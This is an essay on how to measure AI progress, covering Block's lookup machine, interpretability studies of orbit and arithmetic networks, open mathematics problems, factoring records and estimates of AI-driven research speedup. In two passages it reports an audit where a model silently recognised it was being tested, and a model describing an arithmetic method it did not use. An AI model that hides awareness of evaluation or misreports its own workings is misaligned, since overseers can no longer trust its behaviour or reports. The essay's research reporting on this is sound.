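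Block answers the objection that nobody could build the machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because his target is a definition of intelligence. The obstacle to building it is the number of possible conversations. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

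This is a good reply about definitions, but testers deal with machines of limited size. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it could store almost none of those conversations. If it talks sensibly for an hour about whatever a judge chooses, it can't be relying on lookup alone. But the answers to a short, fixed test of 1,000 benchmark questions fit in a very small file, and a model that has memorised leaked questions can answer them by lookup, as Block's impossibly large machine does in conversation.

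*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound*, a later reply, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process. Block had tried to answer such replies in advance by extending the example to a robot whose table covers everything it could sense and do.

### The case for ignoring mechanisms

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes the opposite position. Its first principle is that definitions of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes. Morris and colleagues reason that a system could do everything people expect of AGI without thinking or understanding as people do, and without being conscious. These requirements may be unnecessary for any task, and scientists have no agreed way to test for consciousness.

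The framework grades systems by performance and generality, and Burnell and colleagues call human capabilities "a key reference point" for both. A "competent" system, for instance, must match at least the median skilled adult. Ignoring mechanisms therefore doesn't avoid the comparison with people, because capabilities still have to be measured on some scale.

Block and Morris disagree less than they seem to, because Block asks what intelligence is and Morris asks what a system can do. If someone could build a lookup machine that covered every possible task, it would be as useful to an employer, and as dangerous in the wrong hands, as a machine that reasoned. But real tests cover only some tasks, and two systems with equal scores may behave very differently on the rest. Knowing how the systems work might reveal which one will fail. This is the best practical reason to study mechanisms, and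 it means that a claim about a system's mechanism is useful for measuring progress if it improves on predictions made from test scores alone.

Researchers have tried to identify a system's mechanisms by checking it against a list of necessary components, by inferring its process from its mistakes, and by examining the network directly.

### Lists of necessary components

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that machines needed causal models of the world, an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology, and the ability to build new concepts from old ones. Part of their evidence came from Frostbite, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A learning system called DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a human tester, despite having played for about 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long.

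Four years later, EfficientZero had a median score above the human level across 26 such games after only two hours of play on each. It planned with a learned model of each game, which supports one item on the list. But its developers hadn't given it any intuitive physics or psychology, so those items weren't necessary for learning most of these games quickly.

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, published a more detailed plan in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The proposed system has six modules, including a short-term memory, a module that scores how desirable a situation is, and a world model that predicts the results of possible actions. LeCun wanted the world model to predict abstract features of what comes next and leave out unpredictable details. This design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

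Researchers have since built several JEPAs, and their results show why a list of components is hard to use as a checklist. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained small JEPAs on videos of simulated pendulums and springs. After seeing two images, each model had to forecast the next 20 seconds of motion. For a simple pendulum, the typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians, or about 50 degrees. The error fell to about 13 degrees when the model made its forecasts through learned equations of motion. Both versions could count as a "world model" on LeCun's list, even though one was much more accurate.

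*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) gives a newer list, starting from the AGI scores of Hendrycks and colleagues. It expects ordinary engineering to close most of the remaining gaps, and considers continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience, the most likely to need a breakthrough. By late 2026 developers had found a way around part of this problem. For example, OpenAI's memory system brought GPT-6 Astra close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing the network. Saved notes were enough for short games, but it is much less clear that they could replace what an employee learns in a year.

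These lists are based on people, as Lake's title makes explicit. They are useful for deciding what to work on next, but they are poor measures of progress. A component can be present and work badly, or be absent and turn out not to matter, and having four modules out of six doesn't make a system two thirds of an AGI.

### A network that predicted orbits without the law of gravity

A system's mistakes can reveal how it reaches its answers, even when its correct answers don't. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) takes its test case from astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law applies to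 many problems that Kepler's ellipses can't solve.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters and learned to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then checked whether it had learned Newton's law along the way:

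1. They trained the network further on about 9,000 systems, this time to output the strength of the gravitational force.
2. They had it estimate the force at other points, in systems for which it had seen only two force values each.
3. They used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its estimates, and repeated the search on five different samples.

The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of the five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and three of the formulas did not include distance. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

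Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it used separate rules of thumb for different data. The result clearly shows that the network had not learned to apply Newton's law. It is weaker evidence for separate rules, because a formula search always returns some formula. If the estimates are inaccurate, the search may fit a different odd formula to the errors in each sample.

Their main test, the inductive bias probe, works without a formula search. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which the right output depended only on the planets' state, meaning their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each. If what the network had learned was organised around that state, the copies should have given similar outputs for similar states, but they often didn't.

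A version of the probe for the board game Othello gave a more puzzling result. One score measures how often a network gives the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The other measures how often it gives different answers for different boards. (A network that always gave the same answer would do perfectly on the first and get nothing on the second.) Here are the results for a transformer with and without training on 20 million games, along with its accuracy at learning to say which colour had more pieces:

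| | Without training on games | With training on games |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for the same board | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different answers for different boards | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on which colour has more pieces | 75.4% | 95.6% |

Training on games cut the transformer's errors on the new task from about 25% to 4%, even though the training had taught it nothing useful about the board according to the probe's two scores. Across all the networks in the study, better probe scores tended to go with better results on new tasks, but for this transformer, a direct test of the new task was much more informative.

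### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the format of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Even after training, its internal map of space was distorted (R² of about 0.86), so it couldn't work out the distances needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

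Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions a network could use. They then tried to recover physical quantities from the networks' internal activity with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of internal values:

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Long forecasts |
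|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The network that predicted a planet's motion from two past positions calculated forces, as Newton would have, while the one that used 100 fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. The second predicted better because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise. Ranking the networks by whether they had found the deeper law would therefore have put the less accurate one first. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data, which would justify that ranking.

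Their task was also easier than the original one. Every star had the same mass, so the pull on a planet depended only on where it was. In the solar systems that Vafa and colleagues simulated, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. Working out a star's mass takes at least three positions of a planet, because two show only how fast the planet is moving and a third is needed to show how its velocity is changing. A network with only two positions could not have predicted those orbits reliably, even if it had learned the correct physics.

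Christou and colleagues used tokens again, but trained a network to also learn each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant throughout an orbit. The network's forecasts improved, even though it didn't use the extra output to make them. But they also found that extracting a more accurate physical quantity from a network doesn't always make its long forecasts more reliable.

### Whether language models find the law

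The orbit networks were small and trained only on orbits, so their results are weak evidence about large language models, whose training data includes Newton's work. Vafa and colleagues ran a brief test of three models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and had to supply the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and all three models are now old.

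Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, designed a test that comes closer to what scientists do. It has 22 simulated worlds with invented physics, such as forces that change over time or invisible particles. An AI agent places test particles, observes how they move, revises its ideas, and then submits a program that predicts motion and a written explanation. The agent passes if the program's squared error is below 10% of the variation in the particles' paths and the explanation earns at least 90% of the marks under an expert's scoring guide.

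The best of eleven models passed about half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to discover something hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. Scoring explanations separately from predictions is an easy way to find out whether a system has identified a law or only fitted a curve, and it doesn't require access to the network. The explanation scores depend on the judge, which here was another language model, Claude Opus 4.6.

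These tests measure what a system has learned about a world, but not how it learned it. Wiemann and colleagues cite a study of AI agents in eight scientific fields, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of their written reasoning and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%, even when they reached correct answers. An agent that works this way may do well on familiar problems but badly on surprising ones.

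MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa's hope that success on problems where researchers know the true laws will justify "greater faith" in a model's predictions on problems where they don't. That would be valuable, but it is still mostly a hope. Someone would have to show that models that do better on the known problems also do better on the unknown ones.

### Reading an algorithm from a network

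Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its internal numbers. Its best-known success is a tiny network that Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. A clock does the same with 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2. With 12 in place of 113, the network's method works like this:

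1. Turn each number into an angle. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°.
2. Add the angles, using standard trigonometric formulas. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The correct answer, 2, is at 60° and scores cos 0° = 1. Its neighbour, 3, scores cos 30° = 0.87.
4. Repeat this on clocks where each hour takes up a different angle, and add the scores. If each hour is 150° instead of 30°, 2 again scores 1, but 3 scores cos 150° = −0.87. The totals are 2 for the correct answer and 0 for its neighbour.

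The real network used five such clocks. It memorised its training examples early on but kept failing on new ones for thousands of rounds of training, until its accuracy on them suddenly jumped to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues calculated how well the network would do if it kept only the clock part of its output, and this figure improved gradually long before the jump. This measure, derived from the mechanism, showed progress that test scores missed, but the researchers could define it only after they had worked out the whole algorithm.

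Language models add ordinary numbers in a less tidy way. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, including one that repeats every 10. The same year, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and combining the two results gave 95.

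Adding angles on a circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit of a sum. On this circle, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°, which add up to 540°. That is the same direction as 180°, the position of 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's own explanation can therefore be a poor guide to its mechanism.

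Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and others that makes language models' arithmetic look even less orderly. It found "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent method. This is not necessarily a mark against the models, because estimating the size of a sum and finding its last digit separately is a good way to add, and people who are quick at mental arithmetic often do something similar.

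### How much of a large model anyone understands

Explaining how a model computes one sum falls far short of explaining the whole model. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team spent years trying to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. During 2026 the team shifted toward research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to investigate why models misbehave and to catch problems that don't show in their written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

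One of the newer methods translates a model's internal state into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One turns a list of internal values into a description, and the other reconstructs the values from the description alone. If the reconstructed values are close to the originals, the description must contain much of the same information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked the audit's findings with other methods.

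Some researchers still study networks part by part. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. In 2023 an automated project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous standard. Using better tools, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work convincing but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

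Even if Cammarata is right, we could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them together prove a theorem. The rise from 1.7% to 90% also measures progress in interpretability, not in AI, because Qwen3-32B would be just as capable if nobody understood any of it.

### Kinds, amounts and ceilings

Knowing how a system works usually tells us what kind of system it is, but not how capable it is. A pocket calculator and Claude 3.5 Haiku add in different ways, and the calculator's method is more reliable, but the calculator can only do arithmetic. Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks of nearly the same design can learn different algorithms for Nanda's modular addition problem and solve it equally well. The only obvious basis for scoring one algorithm above another is how well each works on other problems, and that would be judging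 the systems by their behaviour.

Measures based on mechanisms are also hard for outsiders to check. Anyone can test a commercial model, but usually only its developer can examine its internal mechanisms.

Claims about mechanisms have had the most influence when they predicted a ceiling, a level that a certain kind of system can never pass. Some of these predictions are theorems. A perceptron, one of the earliest neural networks, outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and otherwise outputs 0. Suppose each input is 0 or 1, and the perceptron has to output 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Then w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be greater than 0, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be too. But b and w₁ + w₂ + b must both be 0 or less, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, can't be greater than 0. No choice of w₁, w₂ and b can meet both requirements. Marvin Minsky and Seymour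 Papert proved a series of such limits in 1969. Their proofs are still correct, but adding a layer of neurons removes this particular limit.

Informal claims about what a system can never learn have held up less well than formal ones. In a 2022 interview, LeCun argued that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because this is too obvious for anyone to write down. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

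In 2023 LeCun argued more generally that if a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1 in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens is entirely correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. By this reasoning, models that write one token at a time could never do long pieces of work. But in early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take people 12 hours.

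The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can never repair its mistakes. If the model later finds and fixes 99.9% of them, the effective error rate falls to one in a million, and the 10,000-token answer is right 99% of the time. Models that reason at length do correct their mistakes, because reinforcement learning rewards them for reaching the right final answer.

Defenders of such ceilings can reply that the successful systems differ from the ones they criticised. Developers have added reinforcement learning, tools and external memory, and some critics had asked for changes of this sort. The reply is reasonable, but it means the ceiling applied to a narrower class of systems than it seemed to at the time. Minsky and Papert avoided this problem by specifying exactly which networks they meant and which tasks those networks could not do.

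## Unsolved problems and research speed as measures

METR's time horizon can't rate a task that no person has completed, because it depends on how long people take. Such a task can still serve as a test. If a system proves a theorem that nobody had proved, or finds the prime factors of a number that nobody had factored, evaluators can check the proof or multiply the factors. This is criterion-referenced measurement, which judges a result against a fixed standard instead of people's scores. The system also can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had found it before.

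### Counting the failures

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three for errors in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9.3% of them.

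That figure is generous because it counts partial progress as success. Removing three whole problems to account for the withdrawals would only lower it to 9.2%, but the withdrawals reflect only the errors that people found in a day. Chen reports that OpenAI warned that some of the results without a computer-checkable proof may contain errors. If a tenth of the 372 results were wrong, the success rate would fall to 8.4%.

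Without the figure of 4,000, a reader would see 372 successes and no failures, and might think the model could make progress on almost any open problem. OpenAI's August release was a list of this kind. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives new results on ten problems, which people wrote up with the model's help. The tokens cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) takes to be the cost per problem. Willison also points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. If failures cost the same as successes, the ten results could mean very different things:

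| Problems attempted | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $2,000 |
| 100 | 10% | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $200,000 |

All ten results are real in every row. A list of successes shows what a system can do at least once, but measuring its reliability also requires the number of attempts.

A success rate also depends on the problems. If OpenAI had added 4,000 problems that the model couldn't solve, the rate would have halved without any change in the model. Rates are therefore comparable only when every model gets the same problems, as in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics whose rules forbid human mathematical help. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the test's ten problems right in June 2026. Ten problems are too few for a precise rate, since the standard error is about 15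 percentage points, compared with half a point for OpenAI's 4,000.

### Checking a proof by computer

OpenAI also had its model translate each of the ten August proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intend. If the same model writes the statement and the proof, someone still has to read the statement carefully. People can avoid this problem by agreeing on the statement separately, as they have for the Riemann hypothesis.

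The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. If it is true, a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates the number of primes below x with an error of less than √x · ln x/(8π), for any x above about 2,700. There are 78,498 primes below a million. The formula gives about 78,628, an error of about 130, which is within the limit of about 550.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The statement was written independently of any proof, so it can't have been adjusted to fit one, and people and machines would have to meet the same standard.

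### Two factoring records

The RSA numbers are a published set of challenges, each the product of two secret primes. Finding the primes is very hard, but checking them takes one multiplication. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of an 896-bit number. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, raised it to 862 bits on 3 September 2026, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 sixteen days later.

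The bits make this progress look smaller than it was. The best known method for such numbers, the number field sieve, takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor. By this formula, the 862-bit number needed about 2.6 times as much work as the 829-bit one. That is close to the threefold increase that Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, expected, according to Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* The 896-bit number needed about 2.6 times as much again. The two records together therefore represent nearly a sevenfold increase in work over six years, which better hardware and a larger budget could have supplied without any AI.

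Claude's contribution was mostly engineering. It adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and ran it on up to 2,048 of them when they would otherwise have been idle, but it did not make the method itself faster (technews, 2026, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, in Japanese). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the total at about 30 GPU-years in ten days, an average of about 1,100 GPUs. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, estimates that the 2,048-bit numbers that protect real data are still about 35 billion times harder to factor. A new algorithm that reduced the number of steps would be much better evidence of mathematical ability than factoring a longer number.

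Lu's record also shows that people canCheck a result without knowing who or what found it. Anyone could check the factors in a moment, but reports disagreed about whether AI had helped find them. Hall wrote a day after the announcement that Lu seemed not to have used AI, but kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited GPUs and AI agents.

### A record for elliptic curves

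An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are both fractions. One such point on y² = x³ − 2 is (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent there meets the curve again at another such point, (1.29, 0.383). Repeating such steps gives infinitely many points, all from one starting point, so this curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on.

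Mathematicians took more than 18 years to get from an elliptic curve of rank 28 to one of rank 29, which they reached in 2024, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* lists 31 points for the rank-31 curve. A reader can check the result by putting each point into the equation and calculating a single determinant, which is non-zero only if the points are independent.

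Alpöge and Howell used a fairly simple prompt, but both know the subject well. The record rank rose by two within a few days, after rising by one in 18 years, which suggests that Claude contributed something substantial. Judging how much would require knowing how much computing power the search used and how far it relied on existing methods. The record is also a poor measure of future progress, because nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. If they do, the record will eventually stop rising however much AI improves.

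### Whose problems, and in which fields

These tests still come from people, who decided that primes and elliptic curves were interesting. This matters less than it does for an ordinary benchmark, because Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 and the RSA challenge dates from 1991, so nobody chose either to suit a language model. Selection is more worrying in a list like OpenAI's, where the developer can choose both the problems and the results to publish. An independent body could fix the list in advance and require developers to report every attempt.

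The lack of a unit is harder to deal with. A famous conjecture and an obscure question that three people have tried would each count as one problem. Weighting problems by how long they have been open would reintroduce human difficulty, and would measure it poorly, because some old problems are open mainly because people have neglected them.

Another objection is that such results come mostly from fields where answers are easy to check, and where AI may therefore be unusually strong. Models did much worse on METR's judgment tasks, which supports this suspicion. Other fields also have results that count no matter who produces them, such as a drug that works in a clinical trial or a forecast that comes true, but these take longer and cost more to check. For now, the proofs of 2026 are very strong evidence of mathematical ability but much weaker evidence of generality.

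### How much AI speeds up AI research

Research on AI itself is a broader test, because it includes choosing questions, running experiments and interpreting messy results. Any speedup from AI in that research also matters to people for its own sake. However, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of this research and development. Leading involves more consequential decisions than collaborating, such as which direction research should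 take, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

The share of research work that Claude leads does not directly measure how much faster research has become. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the rest, or lower, if nobody would otherwise have done some of the work it leads.

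The amount of code that researchers produce is even easier to misread. In a July note, METR (2026) suggests that AI code might be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing, and that some of it might have only 5% to 20% of the usual value. Suppose a researcher produces eight times as many lines as before. Halving that to adjust for length leaves four times as much code. If half of that code has only 20% of the usual value, the useful output is 4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 2.4 times what it was. Research will speed up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power.

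Staff surveys are no better. Anthropic relied on one in an earlier risk report, and in May METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size and framing. It also pointed out that people have a poor record of estimating how much AI helps them.

A fixed task avoids some of these problems. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the gain rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview by April 2026. (A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold gain.) The measure needs no human score because it compares the code's new speed with its original speed. But it covers only one task, whose answer a computer can check.

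### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the overall effect is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

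METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate compares the company with its own past, so the unit doesn't depend on human performance. But the public evidence is mainly the rise in Anthropic's capability index, so it has the weaknesses of such indexes, including doubt about whether gaining twice as many points a year means twice as much progress.

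The figure also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and its pace otherwise stayed the same. Including the internal models makes that explanation much less plausible.

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR is independent and candid about these limits, but readers still have to trust its judgment, whereas anyone can check the factors of a number by multiplying them.

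In the public version of an earlier report, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

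### Separating the model from money and staff

A company's research can speed up because it hires more people or buys more computers, even if its models are no better at research. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. An unusually slow earlier period could also make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

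Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes another cause, the computing power that runs experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed ∝ labour^0.55 · experimental compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Suppose AI doubles the labour and the company doubles its experimental compute to match. Research speed then doubles, because 2^0.55 · 2^0.45 = 2. The extra labour alone would have raised the speed to 1.46 times its original level, which is 46% of the gain, and the extra compute alone would have raised it to 1.37 times, or 37%. The remaining 17% comes from having both, so AI's share is between 46% and 63%, depending on how much of that 17% is credited to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%.

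This argument is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure, but it relies on Anthropic's incentive to expand its experimental compute, not on a measurement of how much the company expanded it. One could also credit AI with some of the added compute if Anthropic bought it because AI had given researchers more ideas to test.

A randomized trial could separate these causes better than any formula. Anthropic could randomly assign its newest model to some research projects and last year's model to the others, give each project the same staff time and computing budget, and compare how many in each group reached goals set in advance. The trial would slow down the projects using the older model, a drawback for a company racing its competitors, and improvements from one project could spread to another through shared code. It would still give a much clearer estimate of what the newer model adds.
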